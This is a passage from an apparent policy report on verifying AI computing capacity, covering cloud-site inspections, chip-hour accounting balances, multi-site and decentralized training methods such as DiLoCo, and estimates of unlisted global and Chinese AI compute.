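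Albergotti also reported that most of the chips ran inference, and that Anthropic used a portion of them for training in the evening, pausing those runs during the day. If 200,000 chips trained for ten hours a night, over 30 nights they would do about as much work as 83,000 chips running all month. An inspector who came only during office hours would see none of this training.

### What sharing changes in a declaration

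An operator can declare the location of a shared facility as easily as that of a dedicated one, but it can be harder to tell where a particular job is running. Cloud customers usually choose a region rather than a building, so a developer could truthfully declare that it was training a model in Google's Columbus region and inspectors would still have several campuses to search. They would need the operator's records to find the right hall.

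A site's total power loses most of its value as a check on the number of AI chips when the site also houses ordinary servers. At a hypothetical site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power, half of it for AI, the operator could replace 100 megawatts of ordinary servers with AI chips. At the ratio for the Ohio sites, this would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents and raise AI capacity by a fifth without changing the site's power.

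Inspectors could subtract the cloud load from the total, but their estimate of that load would contain errors. A 5 percent error in a 500-megawatt cloud load is 25 megawatts, enough to power about 25,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues point out that finer measurements tend to reduce such errors but require more meters and more sophisticated ones. A whole data center may need only a few standard meters, whereas precise readings for each chip could require changes to server design.

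Meters on individual racks are a possible compromise. In one of Meta's designs in New Albany, two racks of Nvidia chips together draw about 140 kilowatts, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. That is several times what ordinary server racks draw, so a high reading would be a reason to inspect the racks. An operator could avoid high readings by spreading the chips among other servers, but this would make it harder to build fast connections between the chips.

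Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between a cloud company and an AI developer at a given site is often secret. In a shared facility, secrecy also protects customers unconnected to frontier AI, such as a bank that stores its records there. An inspectorate could accept code numbers in place of customer names, and ask for a name only when a customer uses more than a certain number of chips.

Such a threshold would give customers a reason to split their orders. A developer with 100 accounts of 1,000 chips each would control 100,000 chips, yet every account might fall below the limit. Since Baker and colleagues count chips under a single entity's control as one cluster, the operator would have to look for common owners, shared payments and data passing between accounts.

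Operators can also move workloads out of a building without moving any equipment. Patel and colleagues describe CRIU, software that freezes a running program, saves its state and restarts it on another machine. CRIU has worked with Nvidia GPUs since early 2024. Microsoft's Singularity system uses it to move GPU jobs between machines around the world. Microsoft used Singularity to train its Phi-3 model on 1,024 H100s.

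An operator could move a job to another region before inspectors arrive. If the saved job fills 10 terabytes, a link of one terabit per second can carry it there in 80 seconds, while the shortest notice for a nuclear inspection under the Additional Protocol is two hours. The operator still needs enough free chips of a suitable type in the other region, so a job on 1,000 chips is much easier to move than one on 100,000. Inspectors could reduce the problem by requiring the operator to preserve its scheduling records, which list where each job ran and when it moved.

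### How to verify work that is not AI

Many of the servers behind email and web hosting contain no AI chips, and inspectors could exclude them by looking inside the racks. Inspectors would find it harder to verify a customer's claim that work on AI chips is not AI, because GPUs are also useful for physical simulations and computer graphics. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialized, so this difficulty is probably smaller in the halls that use them.

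Baker and colleagues list several ways to deal with such work, some of which would require the customer to change how it does the task. The customer could use ordinary processors or chips designed for that job, which would remove the work from the AI account. It could also use a neural network, so that inspectors could verify the task like any other AI workload. A weather service might accept this because neural networks can produce good forecasts, but an engineering firm that has to calculate the stresses in a bridge by an approved method might not.

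If the work stays as it is, the verifier could use a procedure written for that type of program. Baker and colleagues suggest an analogy with proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves intermediate states of a training run and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them and checks whether the results match. A climate simulation also advances step by step, so a verifier could take the saved state for one simulated day, compute the next day and compare the result with the customer's.

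Another option is to classify the work as non-AI from its code, from how data moves between chips or from the design of the cluster. A set of GPUs without fast links between them, for instance, would be poorly suited to training a large model. For work that is not sensitive, the customer could let inspectors see everything.

Baker and colleagues present these options "at a high level", without a full procedure for any of them. Someone would have to design and test a method for each important type of program, and a public cloud runs many types. Some programs would be hard to repeat exactly, for example because they depend on live data.

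Classification can also fail because the code that a customer shows inspectors may differ from the code it runs. The traffic between chips could expose the difference, but Baker and colleagues say that using this traffic to verify that a cluster ran only the claimed workload is an open research problem. Large simulations make the problem harder because their chips also exchange results at regular intervals, much as chips do in training.

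A mistaken classification could hide a lot of computing. If an operator with 500,000 AI chips attributed 5 percent of chip time to simulations, a violator who could disguise training as simulation would have the equivalent of up to 25,000 chips. An inspectorate could cap the share of AI chips used for unverified non-AI work, but legitimate scientific customers would then have to compete for that share.

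### Inventories and bills across many sites

Large cloud companies have one advantage over a new campus developer in that they already keep many of the records an inspectorate would want. They need inventories to repair and replace equipment, and they measure customers' use to charge for it. According to Baker and colleagues, the industry's standard billing unit is the chip-hour, or one chip for one hour.

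An inspectorate could use these records to calculate a balance similar to the one for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − (customers' use + the company's own use + idle time and repairs)

A company with 500,000 chips has 360 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records show 250 million for customers, 80 million for its own work and 25 million for idle time and repairs, 5 million are unexplained. That equals about 6,900 chips running all month. The calculation is the same whether the chips are on one campus or in 20 cloud regions.

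A few such balances could cover much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's latest published estimate, as of the end of November 2026, is that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data don't cover every owner, so the true share could differ somewhat. Meta is also less typical of a cloud company because it has built mainly for its own use, so it would have fewer customer bills to check.

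An inventory based on who owns the chips can cover many sites. Oracle's would include the chips at Abilene, even though Crusoe built the campus, and Amazon's would include both New Carlisle and the less certain site in Mississippi. Google alone could account for its seven sites in Ohio, Nebraska and Iowa, which together have about 1.62 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2, the largest single site in Epoch AI's database.

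The same records could also cover facilities in other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment, which they used as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

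Governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad, so the United States could require American operators to keep records on their foreign sites and hand them over. The host country could also claim authority over those sites and might forbid the transfer. Richardson and colleagues also could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which represented 36 percent of the investment. Their data collection ended in 2024, and they warn that public information on Chinese projects is especially incomplete.

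### What would make the records good evidence

A company designs its inventory and billing systems to run its business, and it could falsify both to deceive inspectors. The records would be useful evidence only if inspectors could check them against something the company did not control.

For the inventory, this means visiting randomly chosen racks at any listed site and having some way to find chips that were never listed. Nvidia's sales records could help with GPUs, because the seller and the owner are different companies. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so most of those chips have no outside seller. An inspectorate would probably need shipping records from the factories that make TPUs and Trainium chips.

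The company would have to record its own use as carefully as its customers'. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic pays to use them, so each has a reason to check the other's figures, and a false account would require both to cooperate. If Google DeepMind uses Google's sites, as Epoch AI suspects, the owner and the user belong to the same group. Google could then make one simple declaration where Abilene would need several, but no outside customer would have invoices to check it against.

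A customer that reserves chips may have to pay for them even if it doesn't use them, so a bill can show who had the right to use the chips without showing that they ran. The account might also be in the name of a reseller or a shell company, so inspectors would need the operator to trace large accounts to the party that controlled the work.

An operator could also give the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs each day. This short code would no longer match if anyone later changed the logs, so the company could not rewrite them after an accusation without detection. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about customers, but it could not prove that the original entries were true.

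Physical measurements could test the entries themselves. Baker and colleagues propose electricity meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. If a company recorded a rack as idle for a week and the meter showed a heavy load, inspectors would know to investigate that rack. Employees could also provide independent evidence, since technicians and billing staff might notice a large cluster with no matching account. Baker and colleagues recommend that whistleblower programs include people who don't work for the AI developers.

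Even accurate records would count hours, whereas a rule on training might set a limit in operations. The conversion depends on utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak performance that a program achieves, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. One of their methods assumes that declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

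An H100 can perform about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per hour. If a customer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations and the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization, the formula accounts for 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer that achieved only 30 percent would have used 4.7 million, leaving 1.9 million chip-hours unexplained even though its declaration was accurate.

A lower assumed utilization would spare that customer, but it would also let an efficient violator hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice and helping less efficient developers reach that level. On a dedicated campus, that might mean working with one developer. A cloud operator cannot make its customers write efficient programs, and the inspectorate might have to settle the assumed utilization separately with each large customer.

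## Training runs that span several sites

A campus may do only part of a training run. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, so they could train one model together. An accurate declaration for either site could therefore describe half a run or less.

### Microsoft's two Fairwater sites

The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft connects them through the AI WAN, a fiber-optic wide-area network that it reserves for AI work. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, company manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft put the second site so far away because it could no longer get enough land and power in one place.

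Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 769,000 H100s. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives 369 megawatts and 446,000 H100-equivalents for the Wisconsin site. Atlanta ranks fifth by computing capacity among the data centers Epoch AI knows of. If the two sites were counted as one, they would have 1,215,000 H100-equivalents and rank second, behind Colossus 2 and ahead of Abilene.

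The Wisconsin site should soon be much larger than the other. Epoch AI projects that it will have 2,263 megawatts and about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2028. Lehr (2026) reports in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* that the village board has approved up to 15 data centers.

Microsoft's announcement of the link is weaker evidence of joint training than it sounds. Microsoft announced it in November 2025, a month after Atlanta started operating, but the first Wisconsin building did not start until April 16, 2026, according to Epoch AI. The sites had probably not trained a large model together by then, and Microsoft did not name one that it planned to train on both. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes a looser arrangement, in which the company assigns different kinds of work to different sites. With the same cables,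 Atlanta could train a new model while Wisconsin generated data for it, or the two could work on unrelated models.

The perimeter of the Atlanta campus is also a poor boundary for accounting because Microsoft may not be the only tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* notes that the developer QTS built the site with Microsoft as its tenant, and that two more buildings are going up on the campus for an unknown tenant. Counting the chips on the campus might include another company's and would leave out Microsoft's chips in Wisconsin.

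### Gemini in several data centers

Google has reported training across data centers since its first Gemini models. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of them, on TPUs in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). Google groups its TPUs into pods of several thousand chips with very fast connections. For Gemini Ultra, it divided the model among the chips within each pod and gave each pod different training data.

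For Gemini 2.5, Google used several pods of 8,960 chips each, again in multiple data centers. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, which ran at a smaller scale. Google attributed about half of the lost time to rearranging the work after hardware failures and the other half to rare cases where this failed. Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows, even if all of them are in one building, so the difference between the two runs doesn't measure the effect of distance.

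Google did not say how far apart the data centers were. In a footnote to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed between two and 20 pods, and suspects that these were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all in New Albany. If so, accounting for computing by campus rather than by building would have kept the whole run in one account.

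A test by Nvidia is better evidence that a training run can span distant sites. In May 2025, the company trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, nearly the distance between Fairwater's two sites.

### Why the chips have to keep exchanging results

In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, points out that the chips have to combine their results at every step, so one slow connection leaves the rest of the chips idle.

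Chips exchange two kinds of data during training. One is intermediate results, which chips have to pass to one another throughout every step because a large model does not fit on one chip and developers divide it among many. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. This traffic needs extremely fast connections. A TPU of the kind Google used for Gemini 2.5 has six links that each carry 100 gigabytes per second, or 4,800 gigabits per second in total per chip.

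The other kind of data is gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. Groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model need to combine their gradients only once per step. Developers can therefore keep the first kind of data inside a site and send only gradients between sites.

Sending even just the gradients of a very large model between sites would require an enormous connection. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts of total facility power, spread over 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about five seconds. Fiber carries a signal one kilometer in five microseconds, so a 4,800-kilometer network adds only 24 milliseconds. To send the gradients in about 190 milliseconds, neighboring sites would need a link of 6 million gigabits per second, 30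 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

The exchange would lengthen the run by less than 5 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. By these estimates, a company that can lay its own fiber does not need a new training method to link distant sites. A signal would take only about 6 milliseconds to travel between Wisconsin and Atlanta, so the latency that SpaceX reportedly encountered over a much shorter distance at Memphis probably came mostly from its equipment.

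Epoch AI assumed that the company had already solved coordination within each site, which may be the harder problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run can't efficiently exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because moving data within and between chips would take too long. The hypothetical run is two and a half times that size. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get enough power, since linked sites have more points of failure and need permits from more authorities.

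### DiLoCo and its successors

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a form of low-communication training from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for groups of chips with poor connections between them. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of local steps, for instance 500, without contacting the others.
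3. The sites calculate how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round, and average these changes.
4. An "outer update" applies the average change to the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result.

For each parameter, the calculation in the third step is:

average change = sum over all sites of (value at start of round − value at that site) ÷ number of sites

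Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 local steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at the other. The average change is a fall of 0.07, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, the new value will be somewhat below 0.93. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum produced much better models than simple averaging.

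DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites, but not within them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains that each copy of the model ideally trains on chips that are in one place and have fast connections. A site still has to be big enough to train a whole copy.

In the original experiments, eight groups of chips performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later results were less favorable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from them that going from one group to eight is like dividing the available training computing by 1.5. If each further factor of eight had the same effect, which Epoch AI calls a naive extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. Two groups would need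 only about 14 percent more by the same rule, which is one reason linking two campuses is much more practical than linking thousands of small sites.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments, which the sites exchange one at a time while training continues. This avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round, but the sites still have to keep pace with one another.

In April 2026, Google introduced a version without that requirement, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects updates from a minimum number of groups without waiting for the rest. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data and sends the result back in the background. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group can rejoin later.

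Google used this method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A single TPU inside a pod has roughly a thousand times that bandwidth or more. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1 percent with this method and 64.4 percent with ordinary training.

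Google presents resilience to hardware failure as a main benefit. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight decoupled groups did useful work 88 percent of the time. Douillard's post contrasts this with 27 percent for ordinary training, but that figure is for a system that has to stop whenever chips fail. According to the full results, a system that can continue without the failed chips, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5, would reach 58 percent. The experiments on real hardware used thousands of chips, so the method's performance on a whole gigawatt campus is still a projection.

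Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different generations of chips in one run, even when they work at different speeds. Musk's company reportedly had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its newer campuses, partly because Colossus 1 has a mix of chips. With a method like this, a verifier could no longer assume that old and new sites were working separately.

### How much bandwidth two sites would need

Suppose that two sites are training a model with one trillion parameters, that each parameter's correction takes up two bytes, and that a training step takes ten seconds. At every exchange, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, which is 16,000 gigabits. If the sites can spread this over the whole interval while they keep training, the rate they need is:

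average rate = data per exchange ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

| When the sites exchange results | Interval | Data each way | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 seconds | 2 TB | 1,600 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps | 17 minutes | 2 TB | 16 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 2 TB | 3.2 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps, with corrections rounded to 4 bits | 83 minutes | 0.5 TB | 0.8 Gbps |

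If the sites have to stop training during the exchange, they need a faster line. At 100 gigabits per second, each exchange would take 160 seconds. Exchanging after every step, as in ordinary training, would leave the chips idle 94 percent of the time, but exchanging every 500 steps would lengthen the run by only 3 percent.

Epoch AI gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, or 0.06 gigabits. It calculates that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over such connections. Exchanging results only every 500 steps would still take about ten years, so developers who train over the internet also have to compress the data they send.

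### The largest published runs over the internet

Several small companies have trained models on computers that belong to different people and communicate over ordinary internet connections. The operation counts below use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
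| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved; up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone; at least 8 Nvidia B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open to anyone; 330 nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Each participant trained locally for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the most significant changes to the model, rounded to two bits each. This made each message more than 146 times smaller. A full set of changes at 32 bits per parameter would be 288 gigabytes, so a compressed set is about 2 gigabytes.

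The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 scored 84.3 percent. Llama 2 had nearly twice as much training data, but it came out in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, so a large training run over the internet does not guarantee a useful model.

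*Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) measures the efficiency loss more directly, reporting that the pool processed 63 percent as much data per unit of computing capacity as a centralized group of H100s. The 40-day run sustained about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations the pool could have performed. That implies the pool had the peak capacity of roughly 20 to 40 H100s, depending on the number format. The 330 contributors therefore supplied less computing capacity in total than one of the 72-chip racks at Abilene. In INTELLECT-1, participants trained for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes, or 16 percent of the time, exchanging results.

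Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's frontier model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. The gap between Covenant-72B and the largest runs of late 2026 is probably wider. In December 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that Fairwater Atlanta could perform 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, enough to match Covenant-72B's training in under half an hour. The site has since doubled in capacity.

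Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 runs in the table do not show growth at that rate. Epoch AI had already put the largest earlier runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B falls below it.

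The supply of computers may limit decentralized training more than bandwidth does. Epoch AI compares decentralized training networks with Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same sum would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin miners earn money for their contribution, and a training network would need some comparable way to pay for frontier-scale hardware. Epoch AI concludes that larger decentralized runs are technically feasible, but that their developers are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of computing this decade.

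### Reinforcement learning and serving

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the chips' time goes into generating the attempts. Chips doing this work need only a recent copy of the model and a way to send back the attempts, and do not need to exchange gradients with one another.

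Epoch AI says that developers often let the copy fall two to five updates behind, so that they can send out new versions while work continues. Prime Intellect, the developer of INTELLECT-1, used this arrangement to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes took part, and those that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. An inspector who counted only the updating nodes would have missed 80 percent of the run's computing.

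INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the method works at a modest scale. But Prime Intellect, which specializes in decentralized training, trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

Serving a model is even easier to split across sites than training one, and Anthropic already runs Claude on Amazon's chips in several states. In Epoch AI's 23-site network, the extra signal delay would be about 25 milliseconds at most, while users of current models may wait seconds for an answer to begin. A rule about serving would therefore have to cover every site that holds a copy of the model, however little traffic passes between them.

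Reinforcement learning makes multi-site training harder to declare, because chips do much the same work when they generate attempts at training tasks as when they answer users. In both cases, they run a finished copy of the model to produce text. A site declared as serving users could therefore start contributing to training without new equipment. Inspectors would have to find out what happens to the text afterwards.

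### Accounting by site and accounting by run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. The two cases need to be analysed separately.

In the first case, every site remains visible. The smallest sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network have about 300 megawatts, 30 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to become reliable. Splitting a run among such sites does not hide any chips, so inspectors can still count them, meter their power and check the buildings against their plans. An account of one site would be incomplete only in that it would not describe the whole run.

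A run split across sites can exceed a reporting threshold that no single site would reach. Suppose developers had to report any run of more than 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. At 30 percent of peak performance, Fairwater Atlanta could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 days, and Wisconsin about 0.7 × 10²⁷. A joint run would total about 1.9 × 10²⁷. Under Baker and colleagues' definition, the two sites would count as one cluster because Microsoft controls the chips at both, but the inspectorate would still need a record of which work at each site belonged to the same run.

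Accounting by run would provide one. The developer would give each large run an identifier and declare every site that contributed to it, and each site would report its chip-hours under the same identifier. For three imaginary sites, a month's account might look like this, in millions of chip-hours:

| | Run A | Run B | Serving users | Idle and repairs | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
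| Site 1 | 140 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Site 2 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Site 3 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| All sites | 220 | 35 | 70 | 25 | 350 |

Inspectors could check the rows against chip inventories and power meters, and the columns for the two runs against training records. The size of a model and the amount of training data give a rough figure for the operations its training needed. If Site 2 left its 80 million chip-hours out of Run A, its row would no longer add up, and Run A would appear to have needed more computing than the declared sites supplied. If the sites used different chips, inspectors would have to convert chip-hours into operations before adding up a column.

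The list of sites would need updating during a run, since Decoupled DiLoCo allows groups of chips to leave and rejoin. If the sites were in different countries, each national authority could complete the rows for its own territory but would need the other countries' figures to complete the column.

The connections between sites offer some supporting evidence. Ordinary training across sites needs very high-capacity cables, which the developer could declare and inspectors could examine. With DiLoCo, a few gigabits per second may be enough, and Douillard says that data centers can largely get this from existing internet connections. The lack of a dedicated cable would therefore not show that two sites were working separately, and inspectors would depend more on the training records.

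Accounting by site works much less well when a run is spread over many small sites. A participant could join Covenant-72B with eight B200s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, far too few for anyone to recognize the site from outside. Matching Abilene would take about 50,000 such participants. By Epoch AI's naive rule, they would also need about eight times as much computing as a centralized run, although nobody has tested the rule with anywhere near that many participants.

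A training run that anyone can join may still leave a good record. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose which ones to include in each round, and the network coordinated this through a blockchain. Such a record could help inspectors estimate how much computing went into the model. It would be less useful for finding the chips, because participants needed no approval and the validator did not check the sites their updates came from.

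The organizers could declare the run, but they do not own the computers and may not know where the machines are. Epoch AI infers that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on large data centers. Based on the runs published so far, such enforcement would miss models trained with about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

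## AI computing capacity outside the known campuses

Participants in open internet training runs hold a tiny share of the AI computing that checks on large campuses would miss. Far more is in data centers that public databases don't list. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

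### What the database leaves out

The estimate compares the sites that Epoch AI has studied with all the AI chips in use:

coverage = capacity at listed sites ÷ capacity of all deployed AI chips

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that draws on company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. If a database listed 7.4 million, it would cover 46 percent of the first estimate and 62 percent of the second.

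The 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in Epoch AI's database probably correspond to about 16 million H100-equivalents, at roughly 1,000 per megawatt. If that is 46 percent of the world total, the world has about 34 million, of which about 18 million are at sites outside the database.

The database includes many shared facilities, so large campuses account for much less than 46 percent. Colossus 1 and 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and the two Fairwater sites together have about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the estimated world total (9 to 24 percent across Epoch AI's interval). Monitoring all six perfectly would still leave at least three quarters of the world's AI computing unchecked.

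A site can be missing from Epoch AI's database even if nobody has hidden it. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States, and it leaves out most older facilities, such as the western part of Google's Council Bluffs site.

Ownership figures also suggest that well-known companies own much of the unlisted capacity. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the world's AI computing to five large companies, including Amazon and Google. Even if these companies owned every site in the database, they would own another 25 percent of the world's AI computing elsewhere, which is nearly half of all unlisted capacity. An inspectorate could therefore begin by asking them for their records. This calculation combines figures from different dates, and if the database's true coverage were close to 79 percent, the calculation would no longer show that the five own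 any unlisted capacity.

Epoch AI's database has grown quickly from the 13 American sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI data centers*. The next 13 or so sites raised coverage by only two percentage points, probably because the world total was also growing.

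Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract attention and could add up to a significant amount of computing. The missing 18 million H100-equivalents would fill about 360 sites of 50 megawatts each, or 1,800 sites of 10 megawatts each.

### The share that frontier developers use

Much of this capacity has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's deployed capacity at the end of 2025. Other uses included recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, and models for biology and robotics. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for the five:

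| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were probably running. If only 12 million were running, the share would be 51 percent. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how each company divides its chips between its frontier laboratory and its other businesses.

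Inspecting large campuses would cover a greater share of some developers' computing than of others'. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the two Colossus sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 percent of what SpaceXAI used, while New Carlisle held about 500,000, or 42 percent of Anthropic's total.

Even if inspectors had checked all the computing capacity the five developers used, wherever it was, they would have missed about 10 million H100-equivalents. Most of these chips presumably had legitimate uses, but a developer could rent some of them for a prohibited training run. The frontier developers' share of the world's capacity is probably rising. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic both grew fourfold each year while the world's capacity tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half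 years.

### China's official totals

China's government publishes national totals for what it calls intelligent computing, which usually means computing for AI. These totals are in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the total for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit format. This is difficult to compare with Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit operations, because chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

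Later reports often omit the format. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, citing the National Data Administration. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) takes its June 2026 figure from the industry ministry. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports 2,592 EFLOPS for September, citing an official at a Chinese industry research center.

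| Date | Official total | H100-equivalents if 16-bit | H100-equivalents if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

Some Chinese targets use yet another format. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites a goal of 300 EFLOPS, in 32-bit format, for China's total computing capacity in 2025. Comparing that goal directly with the AI totals would make it appear that China had five times as much AI computing as it had planned for all computing.

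Estimates from outside China fit the 16-bit reading better, under which the official figure for the end of 2025 would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up Chinese purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production to get about 1.8 million inside the country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 were smuggled in through 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

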